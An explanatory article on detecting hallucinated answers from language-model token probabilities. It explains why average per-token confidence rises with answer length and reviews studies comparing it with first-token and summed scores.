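# Average versus first-token confidence in hallucination detection, and the bias from answer length

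## How are token probabilities used to flag wrong answers?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and when it answers a question, the answer can be fluent but false. Researchers call such an answer a hallucination, and hallucination detection is the task of identifying these answers. Some detectors check the answer against documents. Others ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree, or prompt it to state its confidence as a number. The detectors that require the least computation use the probabilities the model already computes as it writes. They don't need a second answer or an outside source, but they do need access to those probabilities, which some commercial interfaces don't provide.

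A model produces a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one), and a detector has to reduce these to a single score for the whole answer. The usual method is to average them, but the average tends to rise as answers get longer, whether they are true or false. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) proposes using only the first token that carries the answer.

### From tokens to the probability of an answer

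A token is the unit of text a model predicts at one step. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer words and names are split into pieces. The translation system in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) used a vocabulary of 8,000 to 32,000 such pieces, which let it produce an almost unlimited range of words without spelling everything letter by letter. An answer's length in tokens depends on how the vocabulary splits it, so one place name may be a single token while another of similar written length takes four.

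At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1. A decoding rule then picks the next token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Beam search keeps several partial answers at once and compares their total probabilities. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until it produces a special token that ends the answer.

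The probability of the whole answer follows from the chain rule. For a question x and an answer y made of tokens y₁ to y_L,

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1}).

This product is the sequence probability. Each factor is conditional on everything before it, so the second factor is the probability of the second token given the first, which may be very different from its probability before the first token was chosen.

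Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and greedy decoding yields "Canberra" in three tokens, "Can", "ber" and "ra", with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. (The split and numbers are illustrative.) Four common scores for this answer are as follows.

| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Mean log-probability | (−0.693 − 0.223 − 0.105) / 3 | −0.34 |
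| Geometric mean probability | cube root of 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 1 / 0.71 | 1.41 |

The mean log-probability is the sum of the natural logarithms of the token probabilities, divided by the number of tokens. Its exponential is the geometric mean probability, which is the probability each token would have if all three were equal and their product were still 0.36. Perplexity is the reciprocal of the geometric mean and can be pictured as the number of equally likely options the model faced at a typical step. The last three rows therefore put any set of answers in the same order (perplexity in reverse), so a detector gains nothing by swapping one for another. Below, "average confidence" means either the mean log-probability or the geometric mean.

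The names of these scores vary between papers, sometimes confusingly. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, use "perplexity" for the negative mean log-probability, which would be 0.34 here instead of 1.41. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) turns "maximum sequence probability" into an uncertainty score by taking the negative logarithm of the product, which is 1.02 here. Neither choice changes how answers rank.

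Dividing by length can change how answers rank. Suppose that at the first step the model gave "Sydney", a single token, a probability of 0.4, and the remaining 0.1 to the first token of "Melbourne". Greedy decoding chose "Can", the most likely first token, but "Sydney" has a higher sequence probability than "Canberra", 0.40 against 0.36. The geometric mean reverses the order, with 0.40 for "Sydney" and 0.71 for "Canberra". These two values add up to 1.11, but the probabilities of two rival answers cannot sum to more than 1. *MARS* (2024) makes the general point that the length-normalised score does not correspond to an actual probability distribution. A geometric mean of 0.71 is therefore neither the probability that the model generates the answer nor the probability that the answer is correct.

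Entropy is a different kind of quantity, because it depends on all the tokens the model could have written at a step and not only on the one it wrote. With p for the probability of each possible token,

H = −Σ p ln p.

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it is largest when every token is equally likely. The first step of the Canberra example, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, has an entropy of 0.94. If the chosen token stays at 0.5 but the other half is spread evenly over a thousand tokens, the entropy rises to about 4.15. A detector can average entropy over all the steps of an answer, which gives the mean token entropy, or use the entropy at only one step, as some first-token scores do.

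### Why researchers began to divide by length

The chain rule multiplies token probabilities, each of which is at most 1, so an extra token can only lower the product or leave it unchanged. If every token has probability 0.9, the product is 0.35 for ten tokens and 0.04 for thirty. A detector that flags low sequence probability will therefore flag long answers largely because they are long. Averaging over tokens was meant to prevent this.

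The remedy for this length bias comes from machine translation. A translation system that compares candidate translations by sequence probability tends to favour short ones. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (Murray and Chiang, 2018) gives an example about British women winning an Olympic rowing medal, in which the correct translation scored below an empty one by the third step. Greedy decoding avoids the empty translation because ending the sentence at once is not the most likely first step. A wide beam search keeps the empty candidate, so searching more thoroughly made translations worse. Widening the beam of a Russian–English system from 10 candidates to 1,000 lowered its score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 24.9 to 3.7, and 37.3% of the outputs were empty.

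Dividing the log-probability by length brought BLEU back up to 25.3 at the same beam width. Murray and Chiang trace this method to work on audio chords by Boulanger-Lewandowski and colleagues in 2013. The tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) describes it as a heuristic that in effect searches for the highest average log-probability per word. Google's engineers tried plain division first, then found that dividing by length raised to a power of about 0.6 or 0.7 usually worked better, which suggests that full division was too strong a correction for their purpose. Murray and Chiang slightly preferred a fixed bonus for each word. They also thought it strange that length normalisation changes the model without a corresponding change to its training.

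Around 2020, researchers also began using the average to measure how far to trust an output. In *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) used the mean log-probability and the mean token entropy to predict how human raters would judge a translation. They were concerned that an average can hide a low-probability word, and gave the word probabilities [0.1, 0.9] and [0.5, 0.5] as an example of two sequences with the same mean. Their arithmetic means are equal, but their geometric means are 0.3 and 0.5, so averaging log-probabilities does reflect the low-probability word to some extent. It cannot distinguish [0.25, 1.0] from [0.5, 0.5], however, because both have a geometric mean of 0.5.

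Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, gave a more principled reason for dividing by length. Distributions over long sequences can have higher entropy than distributions over short ones, so they used the information-theoretic notion of a rate, uncertainty per token, to compare them. This gives sequences of different lengths a common unit, but a given rate doesn't necessarily mean the same chance of error at every length. A detector needs that chance to be roughly the same because it compares answers to different questions, whereas a translation search compares candidates for one sentence. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) still describes length normalisation as an ad hoc solution.

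Soon after, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) tested token probabilities for hallucination detection in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*. They ran a German–English translation system on about 1.3 million sentences and had professional translators annotate 3,415 of the outputs, mostly ones that some detector had marked as suspicious. The translators found 294 hallucinations. Mean log-probability did best among the detectors that needed no human reference translation, and it performed on par with COMET, a trained quality measure that uses one. The result is strong, but these hallucinations were gross failures. For example, a sentence complaining about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm was translated as a remark about a centrally located hotel. A wrong name in an otherwise faithful translation did not count as a hallucination, though this is the typical error in question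 answering.

Both the summed and the averaged log-probability are now routine baselines for language models. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, tested them with five models on three sets of factual questions. They measured ranking by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The mean AUROC was 0.715 for the sum and 0.646 for the average. The average scored higher in three of the fifteen pairings of model and question set, all with Gemma-7B. Some of the gap may come from the marking, which counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, found that this kind of marking favours short answers, as the summed log-probability does. Even so, these results don't support the assumption that dividing by length must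 improve a detector.

### From a score to a decision

A detector in use needs a confidence threshold. It flags every answer below the threshold and accepts the rest. A wrong answer that it accepts is a missed error, and a correct answer that it flags is a false alarm.

Suppose a model gives three correct answers, with confidence 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60, and two wrong ones, with confidence 0.65 and 0.30. If the detector flags answers below a threshold of 0.50, it catches the wrong answer at 0.30 but misses the one at 0.65, and it raises no false alarms. Raising the threshold to 0.68 catches both wrong answers but also flags the correct answer at 0.60. No threshold separates the two groups, because one wrong answer scores above one correct answer. The best threshold depends on which mistake is worse. Someone checking drug doses would accept more false alarms to avoid a miss than someone running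 a pub quiz would.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes the ranking without a threshold. It is the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a random wrong one. (Santilli and colleagues state it for uncertainty scores, where the correct answer should score lower.) The five answers above form six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, and the correct answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

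AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so it doesn't show where to set the threshold or how a fixed threshold will perform when the questions change. Gabriel and Wang tested three models of seven to eight billion parameters on two collections of factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. On average, the models answered 24% of the PopQA questions and 59% of the TriviaQA questions correctly. If a detector had the same AUROC on both collections, and in each it caught 80% of wrong answers and falsely flagged 20% of correct ones, about 93% of its flags would be right on PopQA but only about 74% on TriviaQA. Gabriel and Wang therefore advise calibrating the threshold for each domain.

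Computing AUROC also requires knowing which answers are correct. When there are thousands of free-form answers, a program usually marks them. Nguyen and colleagues used one that measures word overlap, while Gabriel and Wang used a second language model as a judge. Santilli and colleagues compared seven such marking methods with human annotators on 450 answers and found that language-model judges agreed with the humans most closely.

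### Hesitation and truth

In most of these question-answering studies, a "hallucination" is a wrong answer to a short factual question that the model answers from memory, with no documents to consult (closed-book question answering). Gabriel and Wang explicitly restrict the term in this way and do not claim to detect every kind of hallucination. A score that works on one-line answers may not work on other kinds, such as an invented citation in a long essay or a summary that contradicts its source.

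Even on those one-line answers, a confidence score measures how much probability the model gave its answer, not whether the answer is true. The Canberra calculation would give the same result if the capital of Australia were Sydney. The score is useful because wrong answers often have low probability, since a model that has not learned a fact tends to spread its probability over several candidates. But a model can also learn a common misconception from its training text and repeat it with a probability near 1, and Gabriel and Wang do not expect their score to catch such high-confidence falsehoods reliably. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* lists a tendency to give wrong answers too much probability among the known weaknesses of sequence probability. A correct answer can also get a low score if the model spreads its probability over several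 ways of wording it.

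## Why does average confidence rise with length even when the answer is false?

The first token largely settles which answer the model gives, and most later tokens only complete it. Once a model has written the first part of a wrong name, for example, the rest of that name is the likely continuation, because the two parts usually appeared together in the training text. These later tokens have high probability and raise the average whether the answer is right or wrong.

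Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, describe this pattern at the level of letters. They built a language model that works on bytes (roughly, single characters) instead of tokens, and designed it to do less computation where the next byte is easy to predict. In one example, the question is "Who composed the Magic Flute?" The first letter of the answer is hard to predict, but an "M" rules out most composers and makes the rest of "Mozart" comparatively easy. They also trained a small model to estimate the entropy of each next byte and plotted its estimates for a sentence ending in the name George R.R. Martin. Entropy exceeded their cut-off at "G" and again at "e", then stayed low to the end of the name. Choosing a name can therefore take more than one step. A token often covers several bytes, so some of this fall in entropy happens inside a single token, where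 it can't affect an average over tokens.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, give an example with a plainly false answer. The prompt is "Give me an explanation about Obama" and the answer is "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone". Llama 3 8B gave the tokens of "Harry Potter" a probability near zero, since they don't fit the question. From "Philosopher" onwards the probability was close to its maximum, because the rest of the title is easy to predict from "Harry Potter and the". These later tokens raise the average confidence even though they answer the prompt no better than the earlier ones.

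This example shows the mechanism but isn't a typical error, because greedy decoding would rarely start an answer with a token whose probability is near zero. In practice, wrong answers usually begin with a token of moderate probability, such as 0.3, that was still more likely than any alternative. Such an answer needs far fewer easily predicted tokens to reach a high average.

### From one uncertain token to a high average

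A geometric mean rises when the next token has a higher probability than the mean so far, and it falls when the next token has a lower one. Suppose an answer has T tokens, the first has probability p₁, and every continuation token has the same probability c. Then

average confidence = p₁^(1/T) × c^((T−1)/T).

If c is close to 1, so is the second factor, and the average is approximately p₁^(1/T), which approaches 1 as T grows for any p₁ above zero. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, state this approximation as a lemma about named entities. They argue that the first token determines which entity is named, and that the word pieces and grammatical particles after it have probability near 1. Their proof assumes these high probabilities and they don't measure them, so the lemma shows what happens when continuation tokens are easy to predict, but not how common such tokens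 are.

In logarithms, the mean log-probability is approximately (ln p₁)/T. The first token, which carries most of the information about the choice, has a weight of only one half in a two-token answer and one eighth in an eight-token answer. For a right and a wrong answer of the same length, with equally easy continuation tokens, the gap between their scores is

(ln p₁ of the right answer − ln p₁ of the wrong answer) / T.

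The gap therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The table works this out for a wrong answer that starts at 0.30 and a right answer that starts at 0.80, with every continuation token at 0.98. (The probabilities are illustrative.)

| Tokens in the answer | Average confidence, wrong answer | Average confidence, right answer | Gap in mean log-probability | Sequence probability, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
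| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

The right answer scores higher than the wrong answer in every row, but a long wrong answer can score higher than a short right one. The wrong answer with eight tokens scores 0.85, while the right answer with one token scores 0.80. With these numbers, the wrong answer overtakes the one-token right answer once it has six tokens. The wrong answer's average confidence nearly triples from the first row to the last, although the probability that the model generates the whole answer falls slightly, from 0.30 to 0.26.

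If all answers had the same length, the shrinking gap would do no harm by itself, because dividing every total by the same T leaves the ranking unchanged. But real continuation tokens don't all have a probability of 0.98, so each one adds some variation to the total log-probability. The first tokens contribute a difference of 0.98 between the two answers' totals, whatever the length. Longer answers have more variation, which can more easily hide the difference from the first token.

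The 1/T result also depends on the continuation tokens being about equally probable in right and wrong answers. If their probability were 0.99 in right answers and 0.95 in wrong ones, the gap would level off at about 0.04, and the later tokens would also provide some evidence of error.

In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) tested how well entropy and other quantities derived from a model's token scores separated false tokens from true ones at each position in a passage. They used RAGTruth, a collection of responses in which annotators had marked the false passages, and recomputed the token scores for four models, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. The collection held between 1,395 and 1,953 false passages for each model. For the first false token, entropy gave an AUROC close to 0.8. For later tokens in the same passage, the AUROC was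 only slightly above 0.5, whichever quantity they used.

The median false passage was six to eight tokens long, so an average over a typical one combines one informative token with five to seven that carry almost no information about truth. The figure of 0.8 calls for some caution because Snel and Oh compared the first tokens of false passages with true tokens in general, many of which continue a word or phrase. False passages may often start at the beginning of a phrase, where entropy tends to be higher in true text too. The first-token result also varied widely between responses. The near-chance result for later tokens matters more for the formula because it supports the assumption that false continuations look much like true ones.

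### Where the easy tokens come from

Some continuation tokens are easy to predict because the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, has split a word into pieces. After "Can" and "ber", very few words are possible. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, wrote while solving problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, meaning that almost all the probability was on one token. The tokens with the lowest average entropy were often word endings, fragments of code or parts of mathematical expressions. A later analysis of reasoning text, *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026), lists the same kinds of token and adds that some low-entropy tokens are confident hallucinations. One-line answers may have a different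 proportion of easy tokens from long mathematical reasoning, but their word endings are probably easy to predict too.

Average confidence depends on how a model's tokeniser splits the answer, as well as on the answer itself. Pagnoni and colleagues report that the average token grew from 3.7 bytes in Llama 2 to 4.4 in Llama 3, so the same text takes about 16% fewer tokens in the newer model. In the running example, a name would score 0.73 in a model that splits it into four tokens and 0.54 in one that splits it into two, even if the first token had the same probability in both. Huang and colleagues point out that tokenisers tend to break rare names into several pieces. Models are also more likely to be wrong about obscure people and places, so averaging can inflate confidence most for the answers that most need checking.

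The later words of a fixed name are a separate source of easy tokens. "Philosopher's Stone" is easy to predict after "Harry Potter and the" because the model has seen the complete name many times, and it would remain easy even if the vocabulary kept every word whole. Later words are easy in this way only when the question and the earlier words leave one likely name. "George" could lead to Orwell, Washington or many others, but in the sentence that Pagnoni and colleagues plotted, the earlier mention of *Game of Thrones* helped to narrow the choice to Martin. When two candidates share a first name, the surname distinguishes them, and a score taken from the first token can miss that choice.

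Invented names may also behave differently. If a model makes up a book title, the words don't follow a familiar sequence, so the model may have to choose each content word afresh. The mechanism should therefore be strongest when the answer names a real but incorrect person, place or work. Short factual questions often produce errors of this kind, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia.

Grammatical filler is the remaining source. Seo and colleagues argue that average confidence rises with the number of grammatical elements in an answer, as well as with the length of the name. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the words before "Sydney" mostly repeat the question, and they would be the same if the answer were "Canberra". The formula applies here too, because the order of the factors doesn't change their product. An uncertain token at 0.30 affects the average equally at the beginning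 or end of a sentence.

Filler is less reliably easy to predict than word pieces, because a model can usually phrase a sentence in several ways. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the tokens with the highest average entropy included common connecting words such as "however", "since" and "thus". *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens are used to plan a solution. Many of the others occur where the model could phrase a step or carry out a calculation differently without changing its overall line of reasoning.

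Huang and colleagues asked 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers with an average confidence of at least 0.95. A version of Mistral-7B trained on conversations, which answered in full sentences of about eleven tokens, gave only 13. An eleven-token answer needs a sequence probability of at least 0.57 to average 0.95. Huang and colleagues attribute the low count to words such as "The", "official" and "is", which typically had probabilities between 0.70 and 0.85. This is hard to reconcile with their lemma, which includes grammatical particles among the tokens with probability near 1.

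The formula fits both observations if c can differ from 1. As an answer gets longer, its average moves towards the typical probability of its continuation tokens. If each filler token has probability 0.75, the wrong answer's average in the running example rises from 0.30 at one token to 0.67 at eight, while the right answer's falls from 0.80 to 0.76. Average confidence therefore rises with length when the first token is uncertain and the continuation is easy to predict, but it may not when the first token is more certain than the words after it.

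### When later tokens are real choices

The approximation p₁^(1/T) applies to answers with one uncertain choice. If an answer contains k such choices, each with probability p, and its other tokens are nearly certain, the average is approximately p^(k/T). This average rises with length only if the number of tokens grows faster than the number of uncertain choices.

A list of short names can be long without scoring higher than a single short name. Suppose a question asks for three rivers and the model writes three names of two tokens each. If the first token of each name has a probability of 0.30 and the second 0.98, the geometric average over all six tokens is 0.54, the same as for one two-token name. A single six-token name with the same starting probability, and 0.98 for each later token, would score 0.80. Real lists can fall between these cases because the first item often makes some of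 the others more likely, as when a model recites the planets in order.

Dates can reverse the pattern. A model may have learned the century of a composer's birth but not the year. If the tokeniser splits "1847" into "18" and "47", the first token might have a probability of 0.95 and the second 0.20. The average falls from 0.95 after one token to 0.44 after two, which is useful to a detector because the model's doubt is about the second token. A full date also contains a day and a month, and knowing one does little to predict the other.

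Other numbers raise a similar difficulty. *Easy to anticipate, hard to compute* (2026) examines it in byte-level models of the kind that Pagnoni and colleagues built, which run their largest component only where the entropy of the next byte is high. When the preceding text makes it clear that a digit must follow, the entropy can't be much above log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, because ten symbols share nearly all the probability. When computation was tightly limited, the models therefore didn't run this component on digits they had to calculate, and accuracy on those digits collapsed. The experiments concern where to use computation, not how to detect false answers, but they show that a token's value can be hard to predict even when its type is easy to predict. If all ten digits are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.1, so a four-digit number has the same average probability per digit as a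 one-digit number.

An answer that combines several facts, such as a person's birthplace, university and first job, also involves several choices. The model may assign high probability to the first two and low probability to the third. The average need not rise as the answer grows, but it can still mask the low probability. One token at 0.30 and nine at 0.98 give a geometric average of 0.87. This dilution is more general than the rise with length, and it affects long answers even when the first token is unrelated to the error.

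Huang and colleagues report a comparison that counts against the one-choice model. They first tested a Mistral-7B model on a pilot set of 2,000 questions, whose reference answers averaged 3.2 tokens. The model answered 13.20% of the questions incorrectly with an average confidence of at least 0.95. On the full set, where reference answers averaged 4.5 tokens, the figure was 7.25%. If continuation tokens were nearly certain, these errors should have been more common with longer answers. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly more spread-out probabilities at late tokens. But the pilot set also favoured well-known entities, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

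## How large is the effect in measured data?

If later tokens are generally easier to predict, longer outputs should get higher average confidence even when they are no better than short ones. Vashurin and colleagues looked for this trend in translation, summarisation and arithmetic. They took 2,000 random examples from each data set, had a model write an output for each, and fitted a straight line relating output length to uncertainty score. They used a Wald test to calculate each slope's p-value, the probability of a slope at least that far from zero if length and uncertainty had no linear relation.

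Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B translated eight data sets of sentences into English from Czech, German, French, Russian, Finnish and Lithuanian, summarized BBC articles from the XSum collection, and answered school arithmetic word problems from GSM8K. EuroLLM 9B did only the translations.

Vashurin and colleagues also fitted lines to output quality against length. They measured quality with trained scoring models for translation, AlignScore (a measure of whether a summary agrees with its article) for summaries, and accuracy for arithmetic. The table gives the slopes for Llama 3.1 8B, with COMET as the measure of translation quality. A positive slope means the quantity rises with length.

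| Task | Quality | Uncertainty, summed log-probability | Uncertainty, mean log-probability | Mean token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation, 2014 set | −0.027 | 0.445 | −0.076 | −0.113 |
| Summaries (XSum) | 0.062 | 0.142 | −0.261 | −0.283 |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | −0.277 | 0.418 | −0.109 | −0.098 |

All nine uncertainty slopes had p-values below 0.001. Vashurin and colleagues scaled the lengths and scores before fitting the lines, so the slopes are comparable with one another but do not measure changes in probability.

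Uncertainty from the summed log-probability rises with length, as expected, while uncertainty from both averages falls, so longer outputs get higher average confidence. On the German–English set, the slope for the mean log-probability is about one sixth as steep as the slope for the sum and has the opposite sign, so dividing by length removed most of the trend and slightly overcorrected. On the summaries, dividing by length made the trend steeper, from 0.142 to 0.261 for Llama and from 0.054 to 0.295 for Gemma.

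### Does quality explain the trend?

A fall in uncertainty as outputs get longer would be justified if longer outputs were better. Translation is the clearest test, because the length of a translation depends mostly on the length of the original sentence. In summarisation and arithmetic, an output may be longer because there is more to report or because the problem is harder.

The slope for the mean log-probability was negative in all 24 pairings of the eight translation sets with the three models, and ranged from −0.004 to −0.175. It was statistically significant (p < 0.05) in 22 pairings, and both exceptions were Finnish–English. Mean token entropy had a steeper negative slope in every pairing. The trend was weaker when Vashurin and colleagues averaged the score over several sampled translations of each sentence, and it was not significant in 10 pairings.

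They describe translation quality as largely independent of length and write that most of its slopes had p-values above 0.05. But in their appendix, 45 of the 72 slopes across the three quality measures have p-values below 0.05. With 2,000 examples, even a very small slope can be significant, so the direction and size of the slopes matter more than the p-values.

On five of the eight sets (the four from 2014 and the German–English set from 2019), COMET and a related measure, XCOMET, both had negative slopes against length for all three models. The third measure, MetricX, changed little. Longer translations were therefore no better than short ones, and perhaps slightly worse. Both averages still gave them less uncertainty in all fifteen pairings of set and model, so quality can't explain the trend on these sets.

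The results are less clear for the other three translation sets, from Finnish, Lithuanian and Russian. XCOMET scores rose with length, with slopes from 0.067 to 0.170, while COMET scores were close to flat. If XCOMET is right, some of the extra confidence in longer translations may be justified in these sets. AlignScore for the summaries also rose with length, with slopes of 0.062 for Llama and 0.126 for Gemma, but uncertainty fell two to four times as steeply.

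Averaging does the most damage in arithmetic. Longer solutions were less often correct, with slopes of −0.277 for Llama and −0.190 for Gemma. Vashurin and colleagues attribute this to harder problems, which need more steps and so give the model more chances to make a mistake. Yet the averaged scores showed less uncertainty for longer solutions, so they tended to give higher confidence to the solutions most likely to be wrong. Uncertainty from the summed log-probability and disagreement between several sampled solutions both rose with length, consistent with the fall in accuracy.

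The average was still somewhat useful on these problems. Vashurin and colleagues rated each score on a scale where 0 means ranking outputs by quality no better than chance and 1 means ranking them perfectly. The mean log-probability scored 0.30 for Llama and 0.25 for Gemma, compared with 0.32 and 0.30 for the sum. A regression-based correction for length raised both figures for the average, which suggests that the trend had been making the ranking worse. The outputs were whole worked solutions, so these results are weak evidence about one-line answers.

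### Where in an output does confidence rise?

A regression on whole outputs can't locate the tokens responsible for the trend. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) divides the token positions in a response into 20 bins and averages the log-probabilities in each bin. The average rises steadily from the beginning of the response to the end.

*Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) reports a similar rise. After position 20, the average log-probability rose by about 0.15 for every ten tokens, which increases the geometric mean probability by about 16%. That rate can't continue indefinitely, because a log-probability can't exceed zero. Tokens at the beginning also had high probabilities, since models often open with a stock phrase such as "To solve this problem". A score taken from the first generated token could therefore measure confidence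 in that phrase rather than in the answer.

A weakness of averaging by position is that only long responses contribute tokens to the late positions. If long responses contain more predictable text throughout, the average will rise with position even if no single response becomes easier to predict as it goes on. Neither analysis separates true statements from false ones, so neither can show whether confidence recovers after a model makes an error.

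### Inside a false passage

Evidence on that question goes back at least to *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2023). The paper used Flan-T5 XL, an open model from Google, to compute the probability of each token in summaries where annotators had marked every passage that the source document didn't support. The average probability was about 0.2 for the first token of an unsupported passage, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for tokens outside such passages. The tokens just before and after that first token had higher probabilities on average.

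The probabilities varied widely around these averages. Liu and colleagues attribute this variation to annotation errors and unnatural wording in some summaries. Systems other than Flan-T5 wrote the summaries, so a low probability may mean only that Flan-T5 would have phrased the sentence differently.

Liu and colleagues then used the drop to prevent errors. In their example, a model is summarising a text about someone's dog and has written "I live in". It has to name a place next, but the text mentions none, so no continuation has a high probability. When the next token's probability was below 0.2, their program tried another token, and if none was acceptable, it deleted the previous token and tried again. Deleting "in" lets the model write "I live with my dog" instead. When Flan-T5 summarised news articles with greedy decoding, this method raised the AlignScore from 0.765 to 0.821. The gain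 is modest, but it shows that a single token's probability can be useful while the model is still writing.

Snel and Oh measured how well a drop in confidence identifies false text. The AUROC was nearly 0.8 at the first token of a false passage but little more than 0.5 at later tokens. Entropy did best of the quantities they compared, which also included the probability of the chosen token and the raw scores behind it. The pattern was similar whether the passage was the first false one in a response or a later one.

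These figures pool tokens from all responses. Snel and Oh also calculated a separate AUROC within each response, as a detector might if it checked a response while the model was writing it. The averages showed the same pattern. The AUROC varied widely between responses, but some of that variation is expected because responses with any false passages had only about two on average. If a response has only one false passage, its AUROC is the share of true tokens with lower entropy than the first false token.

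Snel and Oh also checked whether position alone explained the drop. They grouped true tokens by their position in the response and compared them with false tokens, leaving out the first token because its probabilities are unusual whether or not it is true. This still doesn't compare the beginnings of false names with the beginnings of true ones, so some of the AUROC of 0.8 may come from detecting names rather than errors.

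*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. It introduces HalluEntity, a data set of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT and divided into 18,785 short units, such as a name, a date or a single function word. GPT-4o labelled each unit as true or false based on earlier fact-checks, and the researchers corrected the labels by hand. About 15% of the units were false.

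Yeh and colleagues had other models compute the token probabilities and averaged them over each unit. With Llama 3 8B, the AUROC was 0.57 for both log-probability and entropy. At the threshold that best balanced catching errors and avoiding false alarms, 18% of the units that log-probability flagged were false, barely more than the 15% among all units. They found that these scores often gave names high uncertainty even when they were correct.

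Errors were also more common later in a sentence. Only 9% of the first six words were false, compared with 25% in the middle and 36% of the last six. Log-probability followed nearly the opposite pattern, with more false alarms near the start and more missed errors near the end. In a sentence about the footballer Fernandinho, the opening words "Fernandinho began" had higher uncertainty than the later words "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005", although the false part was at the end. The sentence had already mentioned a "Ukrainian club", which made Shakhtar Donetsk easy to predict.

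The AUROC was 0.57 here and nearly 0.8 in Snel and Oh's work, which fits the idea that averaging hides a useful first token. But the two studies differ in other ways. Snel and Oh used probabilities from the models that had written the text. Here the probabilities came from Llama 3 scoring text by ChatGPT, so they may reflect uncertainty about the wording as well as the facts. The units in HalluEntity were also only 1.63 words long on average, so averaging would dilute the first token less than in a passage of six to eight tokens.

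Neither study tests the first answer token, which can differ from the first wrong token. If a model is asked who wrote *Tom Jones* and answers "Henry James" instead of "Henry Fielding", the first answer token, "Henry", is correct, and the first wrong token is "James". In a long biography, the first wrong token may come hundreds of tokens after the start. An annotator can mark it afterwards, but a detector doesn't know where it is, and finding it is most of the task. The AUROC of 0.8 therefore doesn't estimate how well a first-answer-token score would work. The result is most relevant to answers where the two tokens are the same, as in many one-line answers, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia.

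### Tests on newer models

The results from Vashurin and colleagues and from Snel and Oh come from models released in 2023 and 2024. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined part of the mechanism in five newer models, including two from Google's Gemma 4 family. The models answered competition mathematics problems and difficult science questions, and Zhou and colleagues examined words that the tokeniser had split into two, three or four pieces. Average certainty was higher for the later pieces than for the first in all five models and on all four measures. Certainty didn't always increase with each further piece, so most of the change can come right after the first.

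Tokens made of digits, mathematical symbols or formatting also had higher certainty than ordinary words. An answer's average certainty can therefore change with the kinds of token it contains, even if its length stays the same.

Zhou and colleagues then recalculated the average without the later pieces of split words and numbers, measuring certainty as the gap between the model's highest raw score and a lower-ranked one. If these pieces only added noise, the new average should have ranked responses better, but it did so in only some combinations of model and data set. This is evidence against the simplest version of the length-bias argument, in which ignoring the ends of words is enough to improve a detector. However, the responses contained long stretches of reasoning, and split words may matter more in an answer consisting of a single name.

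Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, came closest to a controlled test of length. They recorded Gemma 4's answers to 24 short factual questions, such as the colour of snow. They then inserted a counting sequence ("1, 2, 3" and so on) of 0 to 20,000 tokens into the part of the response where the model normally reasons, and placed the same answer after it. At each length they checked that the model would still choose the original answer under greedy decoding, so neither the answer nor its correctness changed.

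The summed negative log-probability rose as the sequence grew. The averages moved towards the value for the counting tokens, which are very easy to predict, and the differences between questions largely disappeared. This is direct evidence that added text can change an average without changing the answer.

Padding of this kind is artificial, but the direction of its effect matters because wrong responses tend to be longer. Braun and colleagues tested three reasoning models, including Gemma 4, on four sets of questions. The median wrong response was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median correct one. The mean log-probability still separated right from wrong responses better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.73 depending on the model. Dilution evidently leaves some information in the average, even in responses with long reasoning.

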